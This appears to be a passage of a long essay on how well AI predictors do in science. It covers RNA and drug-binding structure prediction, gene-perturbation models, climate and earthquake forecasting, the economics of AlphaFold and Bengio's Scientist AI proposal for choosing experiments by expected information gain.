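RNA, which cells use to carry copies of genes and for many other jobs, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with proteins. Like a protein, it is a chain that folds under unchanging physical laws. CASP, the blind contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, now includes RNA, so there is also a defined problem and a way to score predictions. The main difference is that RNA has few labels, since only about 1% of the entries in the Protein Data Bank are structures of RNA alone.

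In the 2024 round, 65 groups predicted the shapes of 42 targets containing RNA or DNA. In *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) judged the predictions mainly by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.45 as an acceptable overall fold. They searched the archive for templates, meaning published structures with a similar shape. All 19 single chains with a template received at least one acceptable prediction, but only 2 of the 17 without one did. No group scored above 0.8 on a natural RNA unlike any seen before. The best groups all had human experts guiding the software. After allowing for templates, the assessors found no notable improvement on earlier blind contests.

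One of the two exceptions was OLE RNA, a large bacterial molecule. Its nearest match in the archive scored only 0.365, too low to be useful as a template, but several groups still found its overall fold. Biologists had collected many related sequences (235 after discounting near-duplicates) and had published experiments on what the molecule does. Coevolution, the evidence that mattered so much for proteins, can therefore partly make up for missing structures.

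Groups also accurately predicted which letters of an RNA chain pair up, with or without a template. They did much worse on the contacts that pack the paired stretches into a three-dimensional shape, perhaps because many of those contacts leave no clear trace in the sequences. When the organisers revealed only that several copies of an RNA stick together, groups could not reliably tell how many. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, a 2026 analysis of the same round, describes the same decline, from reliable predictions of local helices to speculative predictions of assemblies.

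RNA differs from proteins in more than its shortage of labels. It has four building blocks and proteins have 20, so each position in an RNA alignment can carry at most 2 bits of information, compared with about 4.3 for proteins. But the gap between targets with and without templates is what one would expect if the shortage of labels were the main problem.

### Drugs in familiar pockets

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the randomness step by step to produce a structure. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 428 recent complexes of a protein and a small molecule. AlphaFold 3 placed about three-quarters of the small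 molecules within 2 Å of their true position. A standard docking program placed about half of them that accurately, even though it was given the protein's real shape.

In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data. Many of these complexes still resembled training examples. Accuracy fell as the pocket and the molecule became less similar to those examples, and the team concluded that the models largely memorise the molecules' positions.

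Another way to test whether a model has learned any chemistry is to give it an impossible case. Suppose a negatively charged drug sits next to a positively charged amino acid. If a researcher replaces that amino acid with a negative one, the two repel each other and the drug should no longer bind there. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* describes changes like this to either the pocket or the drug. The models tended to leave the drug in place, even where charges repelled each other or atoms had no room, though they sometimes moved it partway out. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, published in June 2026, reports a similar fault in predictions for proteins without drugs.

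The test is a little unfair because crystallographers deposit structures of drugs that bind, but not of drugs that don't. The models therefore learned where a molecule binds, assuming it does, and had almost no examples from which to learn that it might not bind at all. The failure is due to missing labels as much as to the networks.

The gap has since narrowed. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its newer system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of unfamiliar complexes. That is a large gain, but it also implies that AlphaFold 3's success rate on the test was below 50%.

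Testing a model on old data can also make it look worse than it is. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* recounts how chemists searched for drugs using both AlphaFold 2's protein models and experimental structures. The models did worse at reproducing known complexes, but they led chemists to about as many new molecules, of about the same quality.

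### Cells at rest and cells disturbed

Biologists have measured gene activity in many millions of single cells, so cell biology seems to have plenty of labels. Several groups trained large networks on these measurements, hoping to predict how a cell responds when researchers turn a gene up or down. Such predictions could replace many experiments in the search for drugs.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep models with methods simple enough to work out by hand. Their first test used data from earlier researchers, who had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line and measured the activity of 19,264 genes each time. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the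 results for the other 62 pairs. The team repeated this with five random splits.

The main baseline added together the effects of changing each gene alone. If a gene's activity is 5 in untouched cells (on a logarithmic scale), 6 after turning up gene A and 4.5 after turning up gene B, the baseline predicts 6 + 4.5 − 5 = 5.5 after turning up both. It used no data on pairs, yet all seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors.

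Addition works so well because genes mostly don't interact. The team found 5,035 clear departures from it among 124,000 possible ones, about 4%. Biologists care most about these exceptions, so finding them is a fairer test of the deep models. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untouched cells. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer.

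The second test used genes that nobody had altered in the training data. Here the rivals were the average response to all the other genes and a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured activity of each gene after each alteration, and b is the average response. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each altered gene. W is a small table, fitted to the data, that determines how G and P combine. No deep model consistently beat either of the two methods it was compared with.

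Building P from experiments that altered genes in a different cell line consistently helped, and the linear model then outperformed everything else. Using what the large networks had learned from undisturbed cells helped only slightly. There were millions of labeled records, but most described cells at rest, and the task was to predict how cells respond to altered genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and cancer cells may not be typical.

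*Systema* also found that simple averages did about as well as existing methods across ten datasets. *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics* (2025) then disputed such findings. An April 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concluded that "the jury is still out".

Much of this dispute is about metrics. Suppose five genes have activities of 2, 9, 5, 7 and 1 before an experiment, and 2, 9, 5, 6 and 2 afterwards. A program that predicts no change misses both of the changes the experiment produced, but its prediction still has a correlation of 0.98 with the true result, because most of the variation is between genes and was there before the experiment. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, published in September 2026, reports that many models got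 misleadingly high scores in this way without recovering the changes that experiments produced.

The results look worse when only the changes are scored. In *The Delta Gap* (November 2026), predictions from GEARS, an established deep model, had a correlation of 0.076 with the real changes, and a simplified version of a newer kind of network reached 0.207. A very simple linear method beat every deep variant tested. Averaging the most similar known experiments gave 0.211. Using the true answers to choose those experiments would have raised this to 0.592, so existing data contain much more useful information than current methods extract.

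### A future with no past examples

Climate projection involves the same physics as weather forecasting but lacks its most useful feature, a steady supply of outcomes. No record of the Earth with twice its pre-industrial carbon dioxide is detailed enough to train a network, and a projection for 2100 cannot be checked until then. Record-breaking weather is a milder problem, because weather that sets a record in one place has often already occurred somewhere else.

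NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a conventional simulation of air flow with learned components, shows the limits of training on past data. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) tested the model with artificially raised sea surface temperatures. It responded roughly as expected to 1 or 2 °C of warming, but at 4 °C its response began to diverge from expectations. They state that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

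Researchers can instead get labels for future climates from physics models. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated climates with different amounts of carbon dioxide. The network reproduced the simulator's pattern of warming and rainfall for tripled carbon dioxide, a level missing from its training. It did worse on climates in transition, moving to the new climate unrealistically quickly when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled.

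A network trained on a climate simulator is useful because it takes much less computing to run than the simulator. But the main uncertainty is which simulator to believe. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) compared 27 climate models in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* and found that their long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. A network trained on one of these models will reproduce its estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Weather models also inherit errors from reanalysis, but new observations correct them every day.

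### Aftershocks and life outcomes

In 2018 deep learning seemed to improve predictions of where aftershocks strike. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a network with 13,451 adjustable parameters on more than 131,000 pairs of main shocks and aftershocks. The network used the stress changes caused by a main shock to estimate whether each block of the surrounding crust would have an aftershock. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the usual stress formula.

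A year later, in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, Mignan and Broccardo matched the network's AUC with a two-parameter formula. A similar formula using only the distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped did at least as well. Blocks far from a fault almost never have aftershocks, so a formula based on little more than distance can rank most pairs of blocks correctly. The original network had presumably learned this pattern in an elaborate form.

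Later work has been mixed at best. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) tested five newer neural networks on forecasting earthquakes, and none beat a statistical model from the 1980s in which each earthquake triggers others at a rate that fades with time. AI has done far better at a different task in seismology, detecting when earthquake waves arrive in noisy recordings. PhaseNet, a network from 2018, learned this from more than 700,000 recordings that analysts had marked by hand. The recordings contain the wave arrivals, but surface measurements may not reveal where the crust several kilometres down is close to breaking.

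People's lives may be even harder to predict. The Fragile Families Challenge, a common task of the kind Donoho recommends, drew on a study that had followed American children since birth. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams used 12,942 variables on 4,242 families to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction.

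The metric was R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 shrinks the typical error by only about 11%, because √(1 − 0.2) is about 0.89. A simple regression with four variables chosen by a sociologist did almost as well.

One possible reason is that 4,242 families are too few. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues trained a network on Danish registers covering about six million people, and it predicted deaths in middle age better than existing methods. Another possibility is that the data lack the necessary information. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the American families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded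 that many life outcomes should remain hard to predict even with large datasets and complex models. The Danish result doesn't refute this, since registers record medical warning signs of death, while a teenager's grades can depend on one good teacher.

### An antibiotic from 2,335 examples

Prediction can work with a very small archive, as it did for the antibiotic halicin, which Javorsky mentions. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and found 120 that stopped it growing, about 5%. They trained a network on these results and had it rank about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. They then tested the 99 best-ranked compounds, and 51 worked, including halicin, once a candidate for treating diabetes. The network also scored more than 100 million other compounds, and 8 of the 23 that the team tested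 were active.

AlphaFold 2 had about 60 times as many labels as the model that found halicin. Halicin's discoverers could manage with fewer because they didn't need each prediction to be right. A list on which half the compounds work is very useful when a laboratory can quickly test a hundred of them and would otherwise have a list on which 5% work. The number of labels a problem needs therefore depends on how people will use the predictions. A forecaster deciding whether to evacuate a city can't test a batch of forecasts first, so each one has to be reliable.

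### Building the missing datasets

Several groups are now deliberately trying to do in a few years what protein scientists did over decades. Cell biology has the most results so far. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, measured about 300,000 stem cells after turning down 300 genes, and used the data in 2025 for a contest modelled on CASP. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results, and the models did not consistently beat naive baselines.

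The contest also showed how hard it is to create a good metric from scratch. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on one of the three scores, the average error across all genes, but teams largely ignored that score because there was no penalty for falling below the baseline. Teams could raise another score by exaggerating the size of their predicted changes. CASP's organisers had decades to refine their scoring, while Arc changed its own after one year.

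Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task. Teams had to predict how altered genes would affect types of cell that they had seen only in an unaltered state. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won in November and credits its Billion Cell Atlas (Illumina, 2026). The atlas records how single cells from more than 200 disease-related cell lines respond to altered genes, which is the kind of label the older collections lacked.

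The results support the idea that such data help. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Illumina's score as 0.44 and the runner-up's as 0.33, with the next five teams within 0.02 of second place. But the runner-up was a pair of independent researchers who had cleaned 222 public datasets, so careful use of old labels also helps a lot. The top five teams all took the measured effect of a gene in other cells and adjusted it for the new ones, rather than predicting from scratch.

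Transferring answers in this way is limited because the best models overestimated how similarly different kinds of cell respond when the same gene is altered. They predicted a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, but the measured similarity was 0.55. They also predicted far too many effects. Altering one gene typically changed 22 to 44 others significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models still add little to a measurement from another cell line.

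Researchers won't fill the data gap for combinations of genes by measuring every one. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs. At the 1,000 cells per alteration that Arc used in 2025, measuring every pair in a single cell type would take 200 billion cells, or 200 times the billion in the atlas's name. A model would have to learn general rules from a small sample of pairs, and the 2025 tests of gene pairs showed little sign of models doing so.

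A British-led consortium called OpenBind is building the archive of drug-binding data that AlphaFold 3 lacked. It combines automated chemistry with X-ray imaging at Diamond Light Source, a research facility in Oxfordshire. The first release, in May 2026, contains X-ray images of 699 compounds attached to one viral protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford. The consortium plans to produce data on more than 500,000 protein-compound complexes in five years, AcademicJobs reports. The British government initially committed up to £8 million, whereas the structures used to train AlphaFold 2 cost billions of dollars.

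The consortium began in June 2025, so its first release took about 11 months. At that pace, 500,000 complexes would take more than 600 years. Much of the first year presumably went into building the equipment, so the comparison is harsh, but the plan still depends on an enormous increase in speed. A model also can't learn about drugs in general from one protein. The data are already useful as a test, however, because they are not in the public training sets and no model can have memorised them, as Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) points out.

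A cheaper approach is to compute the missing structures. *SAIR* (Lemos, Beckwith and colleagues, 2026) presents more than five million computed structures of proteins with small molecules, matched to data on how active each molecule is. AlphaFold 2 similarly learned from its own confident predictions, but the approach is riskier here because the models that compute these structures sometimes place drugs in pockets where they can't bind, and a network trained on the results could learn the same mistake.

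In nuclear fusion the measurements already exist, but few are ready to use. For *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) interviewed 25 experts on behalf of Google DeepMind about how AI could help researchers control the plasma inside a reactor. Britain's Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor that ran for 40 years, left huge amounts of data that nobody has checked or annotated, so researchers rely on validated datasets that may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand test runs. Some remedies look cheap, such as funding at least five data engineers for two years to help publish the data from another British reactor. Releasing even 30% of the Joint European Torus data by 2028 would be harder, because every European partner in the project may have to agree.

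Griffin and colleagues describe a problem in fusion research that more engineers won't solve. Experiments are so expensive that scientists prefer ones that won't fail, so most of the data come from similar, safe conditions. AI models can already identify sudden losses of control in past experiments with high accuracy, but predicting them in time on more powerful machines remains unsolved. Griffin and colleagues suggest a competition to predict future losses of control, with some reactor runs set aside to produce the difficult cases that existing data lack.

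## How much of the science did the predictors leave to people?

In July 2021 Google DeepMind and a European partner laboratory put 365,000 predicted protein structures online for free. A year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins. A task that used to take months or years had become almost effortless for everybody at once. Economists rarely get such a clean test of what happens to a science when AI takes over one of its steps, and several have used it.

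In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) followed the effects from the laboratories that determine structures, through basic research on what proteins do, to early tests of possible drugs.

### The experiments continued

Predictions do not seem to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates, and the rate stayed level or rose slightly after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021. Laboratories were not just clearing a backlog, since more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* published experimental structures as often as before. Experimenters did not move noticeably towards the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly, although Hill and Stein mention that another economist,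 Jerry Qian, found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

Structural biologists may keep determining structures by experiment out of habit, since they have spent years learning a rare skill and many have tenure, even if the work is no longer worth the money. The other possible reason is that predictions leave out much of what experimenters want to know. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. The program also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a biologist may need the shape it takes when a drug or another protein is attached. Leading journals still publish experimental structures, which favours the second explanation, though their referees may share the field's habits.

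Structural biologists, like the radiologists whom Hinton expected to become obsolete, are still doing the work, but they do it differently. In X-ray crystallography, the detector records how bright each spot is but not the phases of the waves, which are also needed to calculate the protein's shape. Most crystallographers get around this with molecular replacement, which uses a similar structure as a starting point. That structure used to come from a related protein that had already been solved, usually one sharing at least 30% of the sequence. Crystallographers can now use a predicted structure instead.

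Among proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, just under half of the crystal structures relied on molecular replacement before AlphaFold's release, and the share then rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, when crystallographers used the method on a protein without a close solved relative and named their starting model, that model was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time. Crystallographers were using predictions to carry out experiments that many people had expected the predictions to replace.

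It is harder to say how much time this saves. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by the Genuine Intelligence Project of the American Association of University Professors' North Carolina branch, reports that structural biologists now spend 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%. The post, which is hostile to the AI industry, cites page 23 of Hill and Stein's paper, but the April 2026 working paper doesn't contain the figure. Other numbers in the post also differ from the April ones, so it apparently relies on a different version, and the figure is best treated as provisional.

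If it is right, the time saved is modest. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, 47 of them spent on the structure. If the other 53 hours haven't changed and now make up 60% of the total, the project takes about 88 hours, with about 35 spent on the structure. The structure would then take about 25% less time, and the whole project about 12% less.

The blog post also quotes a survey in which Hill and Stein asked structural biologists whether they trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation. Of those who answered, 29% said never, 42% said usually not, and 6% said always or most of the time.

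### Research on proteins that nobody had solved

The effect on basic research was larger. Hill and Stein divided 546,646 proteins from a curated database by whether anyone had determined their structure before the release. About 8% had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. For the other 92%, the prediction gave the first detailed picture. If AlphaFold 2 made a difference, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown relative to research on the solved ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, depends on the two groups having followed similar trends before the release, which they had.

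After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that deal with several proteins. By 2024 the gap had reached 35 to 40%. Hill and Stein left out papers about structures themselves, so the figures cover research on questions such as what a protein does or how it contributes to disease.

These increases are relative. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the yearly number of papers in the database fell after 2021 for both groups, by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones, so unsolved proteins gained about 22% relative to solved ones (0.74 / 0.61 = 1.22). The numbers probably fell because the database's curators take years to add new papers. If they tend to add papers on little-known proteins first, part of the relative rise would be an artefact.

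Citations partly support AlphaFold 2 as the cause. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. But only about 2% of all the protein papers cited them, far too few to explain a rise of more than a third. Hill and Stein suspect that many scientists use the predictions without citing them. They also compared very short proteins, just below AlphaFold's minimum length, with slightly longer ones that received a prediction. Research on the longer ones grew much more, although the estimate for 2024 is very uncertain, ranging from twice to 200 times as much.

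Scientists' attention remains very uneven. Before the release, solved proteins had about 15 times as many papers each as unsolved ones. A 22% relative rise for unsolved proteins brings that down to about 12.

In the biochemist Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation, AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure, while people chose the problem, interpreted the structure and ran the experiments. Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 saved the team a long wait for somebody to solve the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The team then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, tested the idea in experiments, and published the result in 2024.

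### Drug development has hardly moved

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists begin by testing which small molecules bind to it. Hill and Stein used ChEMBL, a public database, to check whether these tests had shifted towards proteins with newly predicted structures, and found no significant change up to 2024.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the central estimate is a relative rise of 2% with a margin of error from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. The data therefore can't rule out a response as large as the average one in basic research. Drug companies also keep much of their testing private. The version of the paper cited in the blog post apparently has a newer measure, which shows 5 to 10% more medical patents referring to previously unsolved proteins since 2025. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, are sceptical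 about AI's effect on the industry as a whole.

Hill and Stein doubt that scientists had already solved the structures of the proteins worth targeting, because an American government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project. Researchers first have to establish what the protein does and whether changing it would help a patient, which takes experiments on cells and animals. If so, the rise in basic research may lead to drug projects later. But in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill argues that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change its pace.

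### Which structures will train the next model?

AlphaFold 2 learned from what experimenters had chosen to study, so their choices since 2021 will shape its successors. Here the studies disagree.

The more encouraging study is by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, for the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group. It found that scientists whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more structures than other structural biologists. Their structures were also more novel, though often less sharp, perhaps because unfamiliar proteins are harder to solve. Laboratories that used AlphaFold 2 in their methods published 11.5% more papers.

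These differences are between people who adopted a tool and people who didn't. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched the groups on publication history, discipline and location, but they acknowledge that the adopters may already have been more innovative or better funded. The flat total that Hill and Stein found is another reason for caution. If AlphaFold 2 had made its many users 50% more productive, the total number of deposits should have risen noticeably unless everybody else deposited fewer.

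Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins instead of scientists. For each of about 530,000 proteins, they calculated the share of the chain that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence and tested whether deposits grew more where that share was higher. For a fully covered protein, total deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that laboratories did produce were more often of close relatives of proteins solved long ago. These figures come from the June 2026 version of the paper, which they issued as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November.

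The mix of deposited structures also changed. Structures showing a protein in a new conformation (another shape the same protein can take) or attached to another molecule became more common, while those from new protein families or with new folds became rarer. Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects. A good prediction makes an experiment that would only confirm the basic shape less worthwhile, but it makes a more ambitious experiment easier because the team starts with the basic shape.

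The result is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's. If laboratories had moved strongly towards well-predicted proteins, the average confidence score of the structures they deposit should have risen, but Hill and Stein found that it fell by about one point. Mohnen and Gans adjust for other differences between proteins, which a simple average can't do, but the adjustment may be incomplete because coverage isn't random. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports a widening frontier, as does the Innovation Growth Lab. Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies compare, since scientists who use AlphaFold 2 could be more adventurous than their colleagues even while good predictions draw the field as a whole towards familiar proteins.

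If Mohnen and Gans are right, the next models will have more data but not necessarily broader data. Suppose that laboratories used to deposit 36 first structures and 64 follow-ups a year. If follow-ups rise by 64% and first structures stay the same, the yearly total grows from 100 to 141, which matches their overall figure, but the share of first structures falls from 36% to 26%. (The split is illustrative.)

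The extra follow-ups are valuable because the AlphaFold models are weak on both alternative shapes and attached drugs. But more drug complexes with well-known proteins would do little to improve predictions for unfamiliar pockets, so a successor might score better on average and still fail on the same remote proteins.

No laboratory has much reason to correct this, because a team that solves the structure of a protein from an unexplored family pays the whole cost, while the benefit to later AI models is shared by everyone. Governments have funded such work before. The Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, chose proteins from families with no known structure. Fewer than 3% of its targets led to a structure in the archive, which gives some idea of how expensive the work is.

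### One fast step in a long project

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows why a spectacular improvement in one step can barely affect the whole. Let p be the share of a project's time that the step takes, and s the number of times faster it becomes. The rest of the project still takes 1 − p, and the step now takes p/s, so the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

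Hill and Stein put the usual time to develop a drug at 10 to 15 years. In an imaginary 12-year project with a one-year structure step, p is 1/12. If AI removes the step entirely, p/s is zero and the project runs 12/11, or about 1.09, times as fast. The other rows in the table use the same project, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Part of the project that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that part | Speed-up of the whole |
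|---|---|---|
| One year of 12 | 10 times | 1.08 times |
| One year of 12 | Removed entirely | 1.09 times |
| Six years of 12 | 10 times | 1.82 times |
| Six years of 12 | Removed entirely | 2 times |

The time AI saves on a project depends mostly on how much of the project it can speed up, and making that part instant instead of ten times faster adds little. Saquinavir, the first approved drug of its type against HIV, reached patients in 1995, about six years after scientists first solved the structure of its target. Hill and Stein credit this speed mainly to the faster reviews regulators created in response to the AIDS emergency. By their figures, those reviews made development 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast, a much larger gain than AlphaFold 2 could have provided.

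The formula applies to any tool, whether it predicts or acts, so an agent that only determined structures would have the same limit. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite a similar calculation by the economist Charles Jones for the whole economy. If computers did all cognitive work, about a third of the total, output would rise by only 50%, because 1 / (1 − 1/3) is 1.5.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it overstates the time saved if a team would have solved the structure alongside other work. It also assumes that the project would have happened anyway, but an easily obtained prediction can make possible a project that nobody would otherwise have started, as perhaps happened with Tmem81. Finally, the formula counts only time. If 1 drug candidate in 10 succeeds and better predictions raise that to 2 in 10, the number of drugs doubles even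 though no project runs faster.

Agrawal and colleagues' own model works more like this last case. It treats the productivity of science as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, ideas and designs, and one for testing them. Taken literally, the model implies that doubling any one term doubles productivity. Whether a predictor transforms a science or only speeds it up therefore depends on whether it makes the later steps more likely to succeed. Nobody can tell yet whether AlphaFold 2 does this for drugs, because hardly any drug that began with one of its predictions could have got through clinical trials by now.

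### A thousandth of the problems

Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, gives a much smaller estimate of what structure prediction contributes. In a podcast interview covered by Angelo (2026) in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*, he said that machines predict some things well, such as the structure of a protein, but that this is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kinds of problems in drug discovery. Lilly uses AlphaFold and has a partnership with Google DeepMind, so his estimate does not come from a dislike of the tool.

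The number is an offhand guess, and it is a count of problems rather than years. If it described time, removing the step would make drug discovery only 1.001 times as fast, a much smaller speedup than in the 12-year example. The shape of the target may well be one of the problems that matter far more than others.

In the same interview, Ricks called for "more and more models" of this narrow kind. His reason was that a rule from one part of biology may not hold in another, whereas human language is more uniform. People who quote the thousandth to show that predictors can't do much for medicine leave out that Ricks wanted many more of them rather than a different kind of AI.

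The two halves fit together only if enough of the remaining problems can be set up like protein structure prediction, each with its own labels and metric. OpenBind's slow start suggests that this would take a long time, and drug companies can learn much of what they most want to know, such as whether a compound will help patients, only from clinical trials. A collection of narrow models would also leave somebody a lot of work, deciding which model to consult next, which of its suggestions to test, and what to do when two models disagree.

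## Can a predictor guide research without becoming an agent?

Deciding what to test next can be a prediction problem, because a model can estimate how much researchers would learn from each possible experiment. Bengio and colleagues base their case for Scientist AI in research on this idea. If it works, a system that only answers questions could also supply the missing strategy g, the rule that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment.

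Their research cycle starts with the data scientists already have. The system generates many theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability, which is higher for theories that are short and fit the data well. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely. The system then proposes experiments whose results would help distinguish the leading theories. People run the experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

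### How much would an experiment teach?

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment would reduce the uncertainty about which theory is true. For two theories with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when the theories are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

Suppose some tumours stop responding to a drug, and researchers have two equally likely theories. The first is that a mutation keeps the drug from binding, and the second is that the cells pump the drug out. The researchers can run either of two experiments:

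| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result under the mutation theory | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a positive result under the pump theory | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the mutation theory after a positive result | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the mutation theory after a negative result | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Average uncertainty left (bits) | 0.47 | 0.993 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.53 | 0.007 |

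If A comes out positive, the probability of the mutation theory rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If A comes out negative, it falls to 0.1. Either way, 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the experiment provides 0.53 bits of information. Experiment B barely changes the probabilities, so researchers would need at least 73 runs of B to learn as much as they would from one run of A.

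But the calculation doesn't include the time each experiment takes. If A takes a year to set up and B takes a day, 150 runs of B would take five months and give more information than A, unless they all share the same hidden fault.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes someone has already listed the theories and the possible experiments. Suppose the real cause is bacteria in the tumour that break down the drug, and nobody has considered this. In experiment C, researchers give an antibiotic first and see whether the drug works again. The chance of a positive result is 0.95 if bacteria are to blame and 0.05 under either of the other theories. If only the mutation and the pump are on the list, C has an expected gain of zero, because both theories predict the same result. If the researchers add the bacteria with a probability of 10% and give the other two theories 45% each,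 the expected gain from C rises to about 0.30 bits.

Bengio and colleagues expect the system to write the lists itself. One part would generate theories, and a separate network would generate experiments, favouring those with a higher expected gain. To teach a further network to estimate the gain, the computer would pick an experiment, pick a theory according to its probability, and simulate the result. It would then divide the result's probability under that theory by its average probability across the theories, and take the logarithm. In the example, a positive result of A under the mutation theory scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 and a negative one scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Over many simulated runs, nine-tenths of them positive, the average is again 0.53.

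This removes the handwritten lists but keeps the assumption behind them. Every simulated result comes from a theory the system has already generated, so a result that no current theory predicts never enters the calculation. Bengio and colleagues admit that the system may miss better theories, and compare its search to that of a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they propose giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. That would stop it from overlooking known ideas, but in open-ended research the right theory is often one that nobody has proposed yet.

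People miss theories too, and an agent that chose its experiments by the same formula would also ignore experiment C, so this weakness isn't specific to predictors. Unplanned observations might reveal the bacteria to a predictor, an agent or a human scientist, but only if someone or something notices that the results fit none of the current theories.

### LawZero's turn towards agents

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Its main theoretical result on Scientist AI so far is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In that paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that, under stated assumptions, their training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals.

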